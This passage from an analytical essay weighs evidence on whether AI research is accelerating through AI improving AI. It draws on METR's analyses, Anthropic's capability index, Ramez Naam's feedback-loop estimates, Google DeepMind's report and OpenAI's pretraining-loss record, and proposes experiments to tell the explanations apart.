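|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Tadepalli's model) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
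| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.33 (labour's rough share of spending) | 8 times | 27 times |

A 27-fold speedup is hard to believe, given that AI systems still can't run major training work on their own. So if labour has a weight of only a third, something else probably caused part of the acceleration. More experimental compute would lower all these figures. With equal weights, tripling both labour and compute gives the same progress as nine times the labour alone.

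Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A tenfold speedup doesn't by itself show that the feedback loop is strong enough for that. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. Even if AI gave Anthropic's staff no help a year ago and makes them ten times as productive today, their productivity has risen by about 8 percent per index point, well below the 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate self-sustaining acceleration would need.

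In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) reaches a mixed verdict on the loop by asking three questions: how much research labour comes from more capable AI, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much capability comes from that effort. The first link now looks much stronger to Davidson than before. On the second, a shortage of experimental compute has not stopped progress from roughly doubling, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The third looks somewhat stronger, because part of the recent progress came from improvements, such as reinforcement learning, that were easier to make than expected.

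If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased its experimental compute along with its labour, the evidence on the second link is weaker than it seems, because we can't tell from Anthropic's progress how well labour works when compute stays fixed. Either way, Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later.

### Reasons to think the loop is weak

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September that AI would not improve itself explosively any time soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that keeping up the past pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

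Suppose that each improvement in AI supplies a fifth of the effort needed for another of the same size. Ten points of progress from people and new chips then lead to two more points, those lead to another 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. Feedback of that strength makes progress 25 percent faster, and feedback half as strong makes it 11 percent faster. The loop can keep going without outside help only if each improvement supplies all the effort for the next. On this reading, Naam thinks the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

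METR's figures imply a stronger loop, but not a self-sustaining one. If AI's help raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old one, a loop with 40 percent of the strength needed to sustain itself would explain the increase. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the figure would be 25 percent, not far above Naam's range. Progress can therefore double while the loop is well short of sustaining itself. This simple calculation assumes the loop's strength is constant, but it could rise with each new model.

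Google DeepMind's October report is the clearest evidence against a general acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company saw no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

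Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if improvements keep getting harder to find, because AI could then be doing a growing share of the research while only just keeping the pace steady. The interview could also reflect gains made after the October report. But the October report was based on a measured trend, so it deserves more weight until the company publishes new figures.

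Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in everyday research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The measure is the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a person would need. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's, which implies in-house figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the extrapolations are still 33 and 41 times the in-house figures.

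Those gaps are too large to ignore, but an 80 percent standard can be misleading for ordinary work. People make vague requests, and sometimes impossible ones. If a fifth of the requests at every task length were impossible, even a perfect system would barely reach 80 percent. Naam also had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration, and rightly criticises it for publishing so little.

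### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a measure that depends less on how people use its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies track how well their models predict text, measured before the later stages of training. Pachocki released OpenAI's own record as a first step.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a model reads a text and assigns a probability to each next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The table converts the values in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into the typical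 probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Where OpenAI places it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Where it expects further transformative capabilities |

METR then fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls about as much in nine months as it would have in five years at the old rate. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, so the result doesn't depend on it.

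This is surprising because loss normally falls ever more slowly when compute grows at a steady percentage rate. OpenAI either greatly increased its pretraining compute, found much better methods, or did both. A chart of loss against time can't distinguish these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would show whether the new models lie on the old curve, in which case compute would explain the change, or below it, which would mean OpenAI had found better methods.

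The acceleration might also reflect the end of a delay at OpenAI. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described its model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then caught up on computing, and that METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

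The longer record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4 in early 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. That is about twice the rate METR found before February 2026 and about a quarter of the rate since. If the company had stored up two years of improvements, this average would be a better guide to its underlying pace.

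Part of the pattern might come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and a steady improvement across several recent models would be hard to produce by accident.

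Loss is also a poor measure of what a finished model can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4, gives this as a reason not to rely on loss alone.

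Loss can also improve a lot without a matching change in capability. Two broader capability indices show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when they write out their reasoning. A model could then be much better at predicting the next token without gaining as much from thinking for longer.

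### What would tell the explanations apart

One year of faster progress is not enough to identify the cause. If Anthropic's index rose by 29 points in the last year and by about 15 a year before that, at least three explanations fit. The index could have had a one-time jump of 14 points, like the one from agents in the apple-picking model. Anthropic could have used more computing power, or its research could be compounding. These explanations lead to different predictions for the next year.

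| Explanation | If computing keeps growing as it did last year | If the stock of computing stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | About 15 points | Fewer than 15 |
| More computing | About 29 points | Far fewer than 29 |
| Compounding | More than 29 points | Above 29 only if the loop is strong enough to sustain itself |

The answer is probably a mixture. dprkay's version, a jump followed by a faster pace, would give about 25 points next year, and a second year of data might not distinguish that from 29. It would help if companies published the date and score of every internal model and the computing they used for experiments. Computing won't stay fixed, but analysts could compare periods when it grew quickly with periods when it grew slowly.

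An experiment would be more informative than polls of the staff, even if it covered only a few projects for a few weeks. Anthropic could give some research teams its newest model and leave others with one from six months earlier, with the same experimental compute for both. The difference in results would show how much the newer model helped. If the company repeated this with each generation and the difference kept growing, that would be direct evidence of compounding. The experiment would slow some teams down, which is a real drawback for a company competing with others.

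None of this would show whether the progress was broad. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A useful check would be to repeat the tests in which agents spend days on open-ended questions and experts grade the papers. If the index keeps rising twice as fast and the papers are still rejected for the same reasons, the acceleration is probably confined to work that can be clearly scored.
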